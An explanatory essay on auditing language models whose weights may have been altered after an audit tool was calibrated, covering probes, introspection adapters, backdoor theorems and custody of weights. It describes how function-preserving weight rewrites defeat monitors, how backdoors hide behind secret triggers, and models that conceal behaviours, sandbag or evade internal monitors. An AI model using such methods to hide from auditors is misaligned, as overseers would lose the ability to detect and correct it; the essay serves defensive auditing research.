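# Auditing an AI model that someone may have changed since the audit tool was calibrated

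## What an audit tool is calibrated on, and what can change afterwards

Auditing an AI model means examining it for behaviour that a buyer, a regulator or the developer would want to know about before relying on it, such as a hidden preference for one company's products or a readiness to help with computer break-ins. An auditor can put questions to the model and judge the answers. Many audits also use tools that turn the model's internal numbers into a score or a description. Somebody has to fit such a tool on a particular copy of a model, but the copy under audit may be a different one, and the copy that later answers the public may be different again. Merrill and Medley (2026) argued in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* that an auditor may be unable to audit a model properly if an adversary gets access to it at the wrong moment. Whether they are right depends on when the adversary gets access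 and what the adversary can do with the model.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A large language model is a long series of arithmetic operations that continues a text piece by piece. Its weights are the numbers that define these operations, and even a modest model has several billion of them. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file that anyone with the right access can copy or edit.

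Activations are the intermediate results the model computes while processing a particular text. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. The model processes text in successive steps called layers, and at each layer every word or word fragment has its own list of activations. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Bakker and Louizos examined at Qualcomm in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

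Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which adapts a general model to a task such as customer service. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and a LoRA adapter takes far fewer computing resources. The model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with n rows and m columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A (n rows, r columns) and B (r rows, m columns). Their product is added to W, so the new weights are W + AB. This means training r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. If n and m are both 4,096 and r is 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or less than one per cent. The adapter can be distributed as a separate small file, or an engineer can merge it permanently into W.

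### Calibrating a probe

A common tool for looking inside a model is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and gives a score for one property, such as harmful intent. In its linear form the whole instrument fits on one line:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, w is a list with one coefficient per activation, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The probe flags a text when the score reaches a threshold T.

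Calibration means finding w, b and T. An engineer collects texts with known labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs each through one copy of the model and records h. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind does the rest for probes that flag requests for help with cyber attacks. They convert the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and search for the w and b with the lowest total penalty over all examples. The penalty is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes are penalised most. They then choose the threshold T on a separate set of examples to minimise a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with most of the weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, and Google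 now uses probes in versions of Gemini that are available to the public.

Two rates describe how a probe performs at a given threshold T. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of real cases it flags. Raising T lowers both. The probe's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on T, and it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

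An auditor who has to keep false alarms rare learns very little from the AUROC alone, because a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a low false-positive rate. For example, in a test on 100 harmful texts and 1,000 harmless ones, 20 of the harmless texts might score higher than every harmful text, and the other 980 lower than every harmful text. A random harmful text then outscores a random harmless one 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 2%, or 20 false alarms, the probe can catch every harmful text. At 1%, the auditor has to set T above all the harmful scores, and the probe catches none.

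All three fitted quantities are specific to the copy of the model on which the engineer found them. Bakker and Louizos note that a probe's decision rule is expressed in one model's own activation coordinates. Two models with activation lists of equal length may still arrange the same information differently, and even small changes to a single model can affect a probe's results. For example, a toy probe on two activations might have w = (2, −1), b = −1 and T = 1. On the calibration copy, a harmful prompt gives h = (1.5, 0.5), so the score is 1.5 and the probe flags it. After some routine fine-tuning, the same prompt gives h = (1.2, 0.6), so the score is 0.8 and the probe no longer flags it, although the probe itself hasn't changed. If every score, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, had fallen by the same 0.7, the ranking would be intact and the AUROC unchanged, so only a test at T would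 reveal the loss.

A frozen probe keeps its calibrated w, b and T while the model beneath it changes, and the accuracy it loses as a result is called staleness. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured staleness after ordinary maintenance and found that fine-tuning often makes a probe stale, while compression rarely does. A wrong reading does not always mean the model has changed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that deception probes flag honest answers and respond to irrelevant patterns even in unchanged models.

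Other audit tools also have calibration copies, though they are less obvious. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the introspection adapter, a LoRA adapter trained to make fine-tuned versions of one base model describe the behaviours they have learned. Its calibration copies are the fine-tuned versions used to train it. An auditor who compares weights needs an original to compare them with. Even a fixed list of questions has a calibration copy if the auditor took an earlier model's answers as the norm.

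### From training to use

Going through the stages of building and using a model in order makes it easier to see where changes can occur. Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims.

1. Base training: a developer trains a general model on a very large body of text.
2. Fine-tuning: the developer, or an outside firm that the insurer hires, adapts the model to insurance claims. A growing share of the progress in AI comes from refinement after the initial training, according to the scientists whose findings heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises.
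3. Calibration: the auditor, or whoever makes the auditor's tool, fits it on a copy of the model and sets the threshold.
4. Reading: the auditor applies the tool to the model under audit and reaches a verdict.
5. Packaging and hand-over: engineers merge adapters, perhaps compress the weights to a lower numerical precision, and move the file to the machines that will run it.
6. Serving: the model answers real claims, inside a shell of standing instructions, filters, document search and other software.
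7. Later updates: someone retrains the model, swaps it for a newer one or changes the shell.

Stages 2 and 3 often happen in reverse order. A toolmaker may calibrate the tool on the base model, or on earlier fine-tuned versions, and the auditor then uses it on a version that did not exist at the time. Introspection adapters work this way by design. The fine-tuning that the audit is meant to examine then happens after calibration, as does any other change the fine-tuner makes to the weights.

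Changes matter in two intervals. The calibration-to-reading interval runs from stage 3 to stage 4, and a change during it can make the verdict unreliable because the tool no longer fits the model being audited. The audit-to-use interval runs from the verdict to the answers that users get. A change during this interval leaves the verdict correct for the audited model, but users are no longer using that model.

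Merrill and Medley write that an adversary with access "between probe calibration and probe deployment" may leave the auditor "structurally unable" to audit the model properly. They mean the calibration-to-reading interval, since "probe deployment" is when the auditor uses the probe, not when the insurer switches the model on. Without the second "probe", the phrase could also cover the audit-to-use interval, which is one reason people confuse the two. Another is that some probes take readings continuously. A probe that checks every request to Gemini takes its readings during serving, so its calibration-to-reading interval grows for as long as the probe stays frozen, and no separate audit-to-use interval follows. When an audit ends in a report, the two intervals are distinct, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

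Both are cases of an old problem in computing called time-of-check to time-of-use. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a product checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. Suppose a grocer sets a scale to zero with an empty jar on it, fills the jar with rice, reads the weight and hands the jar over. If someone swaps in a heavier jar after the scale is zeroed, the scale overstates the rice even though it works correctly. This corresponds to a change between calibration and reading. If someone removes rice after the weighing, the reading was right, but the customer gets less rice than it showed. This corresponds to a change between audit and use.

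Programmers have known the pattern for decades. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) cites a description from 1996 and reports openings for it in 56 of 66 test tasks for AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists it as "checked once, trusted forever" and gives the example of software packages whose signature the system verifies only at installation. The remedies in MITRE's entry are to lock the resource before the check, so that the thing checked is the thing used, or to check again afterwards. Shortening the gap between check and use makes an attack harder but does not fix the problem.

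AI models are often used long after they are checked, because most evaluation takes place before release, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes, and the product keeps changing. A provider can change the weights, the standing instructions, the document search, the misuse filters, the settings for generating text, the hardware and the serving software without changing the model's name (Ristea and Mavroudis, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering, and withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) concludes that such an audit measures the responses given under one model name on one date, and that the result should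 state how long it is valid. This does not apply to an organisation that runs a model from its own copy of the weights, since no outside provider can change that copy.

### Who might make the change

The adversary in Merrill and Medley's paper is an outside fine-tuner who trains an unwanted behaviour into a model and then sends the weights to the party that will audit them. The fine-tuner can change anything in the file before delivery and has good reason to prepare it for the audit. In the insurer's case, the fine-tuner would be the hired firm, which could no longer alter the insurer's copy once the insurer had secured it.

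A provider that hosts the model is in a stronger position, because its access never ends. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this as a separate threat, in which the provider changes its system after the audit and hides the change from the checks an outsider is likely to run. Such a provider can change both the weights and the system around the model, in either interval.

Someone with no authority to change the model could also alter it, such as an employee who abuses write access or an intruder with stolen credentials. To mislead an audit, a thief who copies the weights also has to get an altered version back into the chain, either before the auditor reads the model or before the insurer serves it.

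Most changes probably come from maintainers who mean no harm. They fine-tune on fresh data, compress the weights to save money or adjust a filter, without thinking about the probe that someone calibrated earlier. Ristea and Mavroudis take this as their baseline case, and it is the only one that Duan tests. Unlike the people in the other cases, a careless maintainer does not adapt to the auditor's countermeasures, which matters a good deal for the choice of remedy.

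The last kind of change can also happen without anyone scheming. A developer may train a model to get low probe scores, hoping to make it behave better, and unknowingly end up with a model that scores lower but behaves no better. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models learned through training to evade some monitors of their internals.

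There are four positions on whether an auditor can still find out how a model will behave in use when someone may have altered it since the tool was calibrated. Merrill and Medley argue that tools which depend on a model's internals may be largely ineffective once an attacker controls the weights. Defenders of custody reply that the problem doesn't arise if the attacker has no access to the weights. Others would have the auditor recalibrate the tool on the model received, so that it fits any changes the attacker has made. The fourth position is that the provider should prove, after the verdict, that the model answering users is the one the auditor examined.

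## The argument that the auditor is at a structural disadvantage

The argument behind Merrill and Medley's claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reading of a model's internals is relative to the way one particular copy of the model represents things.
2. A model's outputs do not fix that representation.
3. Whoever holds the weights last can choose among the representations that give the same outputs.
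4. So a tool that someone fitted earlier can fail without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

For a probe, the first premise follows from the way calibration works. The second is less obvious, since one might expect two models that always answer alike to be alike inside. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restate a theorem that settles how far this is true at the last layer of a language model. At that layer the model has a list of activations f(x) for the text x, and each word y that might come next has a fixed list of weights g(y). The word's score is f(x) · g(y), and a standard formula turns the scores of all the words into probabilities. If two models give every word the same probability after every text, then

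f(x) = A f′(x)

where f and f′ are the activations of the two models and A is some invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can reverse. The word lists differ in a way that cancels A out. (The theorem also requires the activations and the word lists to use every dimension available to them.) Equal outputs therefore tell an auditor that some A connects the two models, but not which one.

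A toy case with a single activation illustrates the auditor's disadvantage. On the calibration copy, a harmful text gives an activation of f = 4 and the next word has g = 1.5, so the word's score is f × g = 6. On another copy, the same text gives f′ = 2 and the word has g′ = 3. The score is again 6, so no user could tell the copies apart. But a probe that flags any activation above 3 catches the text on the first copy and misses it on the second.

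Real models seldom have exactly equal outputs, and near-equality guarantees even less. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, while no linear map connects their activations. They also found very different representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. An auditor who finds that a model's answers have barely changed since calibration therefore learns little about whether the probe still fits the model.

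The third premise is that an adversary with write access can choose which of many workable representations a model uses, whereas ordinary training settles on one without anyone choosing it. Model owners ran into this problem some years ago with watermarks, the patterns they hide in a model's weights to prove that a copy is theirs. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) called the existing schemes, especially those that read the weights, "uniformly fragile" against changes that leave the model's function intact. *MeMark* (2026) measured this effect in spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses. After one such change, the output scores moved by at most 0.0000029, but the direct check got 56% of the watermark's bits wrong, which is no better than chance. The watermark was still in the network, and the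 check could find it after locating where each part had moved.

### What Merrill and Medley tested

For audits of hidden behaviour, the evidence comes from Merrill and Medley, who altered the weights of seven published fine-tunes without noticeably changing their outputs. An introspection adapter's detection rate fell from 100% to zero on six of the models and to no more than 20% on the seventh. As in the original work on these adapters, another language model judged whether the answers revealed the trained behaviour.

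The behaviours were mostly harmless stand-ins. One model formats its replies like manual pages, and another answers as a frantic sous-chef. Without an adapter, the models revealed their behaviours in 0 to 60% of cases, and the alteration did not change those rates. For at least one model, the mismatched adapter therefore probably revealed less than plain questions would have. An auditor who trusted the adapter when it reported nothing would have been worse off than one without an adapter.

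The result is clear, but it concerns one kind of tool. Merrill and Medley did not test other audit tools from the literature, the complete set of published fine-tunes, or adapters trained to withstand such changes, citing limited computing resources. They also did not test what happens when an auditor recalibrates after the change. They use the term "probe calibration" in their claim, but they tested no activation probe. They also discuss Safe LoRA, which compares a fine-tune's weight changes with a fixed range of changes considered safe. They argue algebraically, without an experiment, that an adversary could make Safe LoRA rate a malicious fine-tune as perfectly safe.

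How much this argument proves depends on which of three claims it is meant to support. The weakest is that an audit tool can fail if it isn't updated after calibration. A stronger claim is that every tool that reads a model's internals can fail. The strongest is that no efficient auditor can succeed with any tool. People discussing the paper can easily start with the weakest claim and end up asserting the strongest, but the evidence for each is different.

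The experiment and the watermark cases establish the weakest claim, which applies to current research practice. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) still applies a frozen introspection adapter to fine-tuned models outside the adapter's training set. This is a sensible way to measure whether a tool generalises, but it does not show whether the tool works on a model whose maker prepared the weights for the audit.

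### Can every internal reading fail?

Merrill and Medley only "theorize" that the same class of change can defeat any tool based on a model's internal states. Taken literally, this claim is too strong. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on small networks that each store a single picture in their weights. A separate program, the reader, has to name what the picture shows. The researchers rewrote the weights in ways that left the picture unchanged and ran the reader again.

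A reader that used summary statistics of the weights to classify pictures of six kinds of shape fell from 96.7% correct to 24.2% when the weights were changed to equivalent ones. Of 120 test pictures, 87 went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The same kind of reader scored 97.5% both before and after the change when a normalising step first removed the arbitrary differences between equivalent weights. The first reader therefore failed because it depended on coordinates that the picture does not determine, not because it read weights. A reader that ignored the weights and queried the network for points of its picture scored 100% before and after the change.

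These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but language models offer a similar case. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) computes a fingerprint from a model's attention weights, the part that governs which earlier words the model draws on, to show whether one model descends from another. It proves that two broad families of output-preserving changes leave the values used to compute the fingerprint exactly as they were, so an adversary who moves last gains nothing from either family. In experiments, the fingerprint also held up after fine-tuning, pruning or compression.

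A defender of the stronger claim can fairly answer that a fingerprint identifies a model's ancestry, whereas the insurer's auditor wants to know whether the model cheats certain claimants. A reader can also be unaffected by meaningless changes and still be useless, as it would be if it gave every picture the same label. Among the readers that Cha and colleagues had made immune to rewritten weights, one reached only 71.7% on the shapes, while another reached 97.5%. Their standard form also covers only a specified set of equivalent weights, and an adversary may know of others.

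The theorem about equal outputs cuts against the stronger claim as well. If f(x) = A f′(x), then for any probe with coefficients w,

w · f(x) = w · (A f′(x)) = (Aᵀw) · f′(x)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. For every linear probe on the last layer of one copy, there is thus a probe with different coefficients that gives exactly the same scores on the other. The change has moved the information without destroying it. In the toy case above, the auditor would only have to double the coefficient.

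The theorem offers only limited reassurance. It covers the last layer, while a probe may read any layer, and it requires exactly equal outputs, while an adversary willing to retrain the model can settle for nearly equal ones. In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, "student" image networks trained to imitate a "teacher" network's probabilities matched its predictions, but linear probes could not find in the students many of the concepts they found in the teacher. This loss was smaller when the students were trained to match the teacher's raw scores instead. The experiment shows that information a linear probe needs can disappear while predictions stay much the same, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. It does not show that an adversary can hide a chosen behaviour from every possible internal reading while the model keeps behaving that way, which the stronger claim would require.

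### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Mathematical proofs about backdoors support the strongest claim, but they cover narrower situations than its wording suggests. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently on particular inputs, usually ones that only someone with secret knowledge can produce. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

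In Goldwasser and colleagues' game, the trainer moves first and hands over a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. The detector moves second and must tell whether the classifier was trained honestly or maliciously. It may use any efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove one theorem for a detector that can only query the classifier and another for a detector that sees everything.

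The theorem about queries assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every training procedure has a malicious counterpart, and no efficient detector can tell the two resulting models apart by querying them. Even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ. But they might still notice the backdoor mechanism in the weights, because the construction is not designed to hide it there.

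For a detector that sees the complete classifier, including its weights and training data, the theorem relies on a stronger assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The theorem also covers far fewer models, only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights comes straight from a random number generator. For these, no efficient detector can tell a backdoored network from an honest one. The trainer can insert the backdoor while using the prescribed training method on the prescribed data, by controlling only the random numbers.

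In both theorems, the detector may design and fit its tools after receiving the model, so recalibration does not help. The result goes further than Merrill and Medley's in this respect, but it is more limited in that the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data. If they were common, a plain accuracy test would expose the model. For example, the theorem covers the sort of claims model that approves any claim carrying a secret mark, but not one that wrongly rejects a tenth of all claims.

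Later work has extended the full-access result and pointed out how little it covers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves a version for any training method followed by obfuscation, a step that scrambles a program's workings while preserving what it does. It also describes a full-access result for arbitrary training procedures as unlikely. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says that the required form of obfuscation remains impractical. It also says that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model does not have, and that nobody had evaluated the construction on a real architecture. The paper itself studies multi-layer, pre-trained classifiers. The 2022 full-access theorem is a warning about the large language models that auditors mostly deal with, but it proves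 nothing directly about them.

### A game the defender can sometimes win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, changed the game by letting the defender see the suspicious input. It runs as follows, for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function from an agreed class.
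2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender has the function's full description and can draw random examples of its behaviour.

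The second step is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and nothing would show which one had been altered.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is about 1 − c · V · ε, where c is a constant. It never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. V is the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. If V is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million, the defender errs in about c out of every ten thousand games. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss. When the class is not too flexible, an attacker who changes very little has to produce a function odd enough for the defender to notice.

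Defenders limited to efficient algorithms do worse. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists too, and for decision trees of moderate size with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is roughly all efficient yes-or-no computations. Of these results, this comes closest to showing that no efficient auditor can succeed.

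However, the result shows only that no single efficient method works for every function in the class, including functions that an attacker has deliberately scrambled. It doesn't settle whether a defence exists for the functions that training typically produces. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open even for circuits of small depth.

### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

An auditor normally has to deliver a verdict on the model, but someone who only wants to use it safely may not need one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues called for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them, and offered one. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a tiny secret mark in the input no longer triggers the backdoor. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the mark can be, since an attacker who knows the amount of noise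 can use a larger mark. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can survive further standard training, so some obvious ways of cleaning a model can fail.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the fuller answer and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs. Suppose the program adds modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and somebody has tampered with its answer to 17 + 25. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 17 + 60 = 77, then 25 − 60 = 65, and then 77 + 65 = 42, all modulo 100. If errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Repeating this with several random numbers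 and taking the majority answer makes a wrong result very unlikely, without the user finding out whether or where the program is faulty.

This works on a learned model only if the truth the model is meant to capture has a suitable structure. The paper's proofs cover cases where the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs only to query the delivered model and assumes nothing about it, but must know something about the task. The paper shows that no method can avoid assumptions of that kind. The authors call their evidence preliminary, and no such structure is known for tasks like sorting insurance claims or answering medical questions.

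*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a 2024 paper on watermarks and attacks, cites a proof of a related result for attacks made through inputs. For some tasks with many acceptable answers, detecting a manipulated input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the answer. An auditor who can only report problems may therefore fail where an operator who can repair the model or correct its answers would succeed.

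### What "structural" could mean

Calling the disadvantage structural suggests that even a cleverer auditor would face it. In Merrill and Medley's scenario, an obvious candidate for the cause is the order of moves. If the auditor could fit the tool after the adversary's last change, this particular failure could be avoided. Christiano and colleagues describe detection during use as "akin to" giving the defender another chance to modify the model after the attacker. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which, under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the attacker's inputs is strictly stronger than any defender who only publishes a fixed model. The attacker in that paper manipulates inputs, not weights, so the result supports the general point about order but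 is not specifically about probes.

The order of moves does not fully determine who wins, though. The detector in the 2022 game moves last and still loses. Conversely, an adversary can rewrite a model long after Zhang and colleagues have settled how to compute their fingerprint, and the permitted rewritings do not change the fingerprint. The failure Merrill and Medley describe requires both an adversary who acts after the tool is calibrated and a tool that depends on arbitrary coordinates, and the auditor can change the tool. "Structurally unable" fairly describes an auditor who has only such a tool and cannot refit it, but Merrill and Medley's evidence does not show that it describes auditing in general.

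The theorems describe a different disadvantage, which comes from limits on computation. In Christiano and colleagues' game, a defender with unlimited time almost always wins when ε is small enough. But if the defender has only a realistic amount of time, an attacker can hide a change by making its detection depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Neither a better-designed probe nor a later calibration would remove this disadvantage.

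Full access to the model does not remove the auditor's disadvantage. Merrill and Medley's auditor has the complete set of weights, and so does the detector in the full-access theorem. More access does reduce what an attacker can be sure of, since the theorem about queries covers every training procedure and the one about full access covers only a few. But both auditors lack knowledge of the file's past, such as a copy from before the adversary handled it or proof of where the random numbers in training came from. Inspecting the delivered weights cannot be guaranteed to supply that knowledge, which depends on who held the model and when.

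## The answer that custody of the weights decides the matter

An auditor who has kept the model under lock since calibrating the tool knows that no one has changed the weights. Defenders of custody therefore say that the disadvantage depends on the arrangement between the parties, and that no kind of tool has it in every case. The same tool can serve one auditor well and mislead another, depending on who could change the weights after calibration. Introspection adapters are a good test case because the people who made them and the people who defeated them assumed different arrangements.

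### Training a model to report on itself

Shenoy and colleagues published the method in April 2026. They start from one base model, M. In most of their experiments, M is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion weights.

1. They choose several hundred behaviours and train a separate LoRA adapter for each. Adapter Δᵢ turns M into a fine-tuned model, M + Δᵢ, whose behaviour the researchers know because they put it there. One such model downplays fire risks, and another adds mistakes when someone asks it to correct spelling.
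2. They train one more LoRA adapter, R, across these models together. Each time, they ask M + Δᵢ + R a general question, such as whether it has unusual habits, and adjust R to lower −log p. Here p is the probability that the model gives to a correct first-person description of its behaviour. M and Δᵢ stay fixed.
3. They try R on fine-tuned models that they had held back, and another language model scores the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10. They then train R further to prefer accurate answers to invented ones.
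4. To audit a new fine-tune, M + Δ, they attach R and ask the same sort of question.

The full collection contains 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, so R takes a lot of work to make. Once it exists, an auditor can apply it to any number of fine-tunes of M with little extra work. *WaXup* (2026), a later paper on such tools, argues that this suits the way people use large models, since training a base model is rare and costly while companies and open-source developers keep adding specialised adapters to the same one. R learns only from models that ordinary training has produced from M, which is the important point for the custody argument.

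### What the adapters found

AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours when asked. Each model has one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly promoting one country's interests. A language model investigates each one with an audit tool and submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. Over 16 runs per model, Shenoy and colleagues measured a success rate of 59% with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

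The second-best method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so rewriting the internals without changing the outputs would not affect it. On this benchmark, switching to it from the adapter would lower an auditor's success rate by about six percentage points. An auditor also needs to know how often the adapter would wrongly flag a harmless model, which the benchmark can't measure because all 56 of its models conceal something.

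Another test imitates an attack on a fine-tuning service. The researchers built nine models that behave normally in plain language but answer harmful requests written in a cipher, with a different cipher for each model. Nothing in the adapter's training resembled this. In each of five runs per model, a language model condensed the adapter's many reports into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 26 of the 45 runs (57.8%), and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. The correct reports described a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but none mentioned a cipher.

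The evidence on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is weaker. Two sandbagging models came from a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With an adapter attached, the two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, against 15.8% for comparable AuditBench models that do not sandbag. They usually got the circumstances wrong. Shenoy and colleagues used a different adapter here, one trained partly on sandbagging models, after finding that it improved results on these two. They had no harmless fine-tune of the 70-billion-weight model for comparison, and they acknowledge that the two models may resemble the adapter's training set in ways unrelated to sandbagging.

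False reports are the tool's main weakness even when nobody has tampered with anything. Shenoy and colleagues say that adapters tend to invent behaviours from their training set when a model has none of them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a published adapter on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked each fine-tune 100 questions, took five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five described the target behaviour. The hit rate averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. On the two behaviours where the adapter found practically nothing, at least 99% of its answers confidently described something else, so an auditor would not have been warned by a lack of reports.

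### A clinic and a provider

Custody of the weights can at most preserve an adapter's accuracy. In their June 2026 forum post, *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)*, Merrill and zekem explain how two groups of researchers came to disagree about whether custody does preserve it.

In the post's example, a clinic wants a model for patient intake and obtains a finished fine-tune of a public base model from a firm called EvilCorp. The clinic fears that the model nudges patients towards reporting symptoms that would make them candidates for EvilCorp's drugs, so it attaches an introspection adapter made for the base model and asks the model whether it does this. But EvilCorp controlled every weight until delivery, so Merrill and Medley's result applies in full, and the adapter may miss a behaviour it would otherwise have reported.

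When Merrill and zekem described the attack to Keshav Shenoy, the first author of the adapter paper, they learned that his team had a different setup in mind. In that situation, EvilCorp uploads training data to a provider, such as Anthropic, that offers fine-tuning as a service. The provider trains the model on its own machines, keeps the weights, and runs the adapter on the result to check whether the model learned anything malicious from the data. Merrill and zekem accept that their attack does not work there, because EvilCorp never has access to the weights.

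Both groups can be right because they trust different things. The provider distrusts only the customer's data, while the clinic also distrusts the finished weights. The adapter paper does not make clear which case it addresses. Its cipher test imitates a fine-tuning service, but its abstract recommends adapters for auditing fine-tuned models in general.

A short argument shows why the boundary makes such a difference. Training starts from M and changes the weights to lower a loss L, a number that depends on how well the model's outputs match the customer's examples. If two sets of weights, θ and θ′, give the same outputs for every text, then

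L(θ) = L(θ′)

whatever the examples are. No dataset can reward the model for having θ′ instead of θ. Which of the two training arrives at depends on where it starts and how it proceeds, and the provider controls both. EvilCorp, with the file in its hands, can simply replace θ with θ′. The argument is not a proof that customers have no influence on a model's internal arrangement, since their data affect the path that training takes. It does show that they cannot choose that arrangement directly, as the clinic's supplier can.

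Whether an introspection adapter detects a behaviour depends heavily on how the model was trained. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a model to slip French phrases into its replies, once with LoRA settings that matched those in the introspection adapter's training set and once with a larger LoRA adapter and other settings. The hit rate was 1.00 on the first model and 0.10 on the second, although the behaviour was the same and nobody was hiding it. A provider can keep its settings close to those the introspection adapter was trained on, but it loses part of this advantage if it lets customers choose them. Even matching settings do not guarantee detection. For a model that switches entirely to French after a secret cue, the hit rate was 0.00 with the larger settings and only 0.13 with the matching ones.

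The tool can also work on a model downloaded from a stranger. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* collected 213 fine-tunes from the public site Hugging Face, measured how much safer or riskier each was than its base model, and trained adapters to report the difference. The adapters also worked to some extent on fine-tunes and categories of risk that were not in their training data. The researchers got these models much as the clinic got EvilCorp's, but they were looking for accidental side effects of fine-tuning, not for anything a supplier had hidden.

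If custody decides the matter, the clinic may do best to change who holds the weights before it chooses a tool. It could ask EvilCorp for the training data instead of the weights, get the base model from its original developer and run the fine-tuning itself. EvilCorp would then be in the same position as the provider's customer. A supplier whose main asset is its data may well refuse, and the clinic would still have to trust the base model.

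### How well can a provider screen its customers?

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests a defence designed for the provider. The auditor is an agent that runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. It can read the customer's dataset and query the model before and after fine-tuning. It can also request a summary of the whole dataset, run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, adapt those prompts to anything suspicious in the data, and write short programs. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks jobs that score at or above a threshold.

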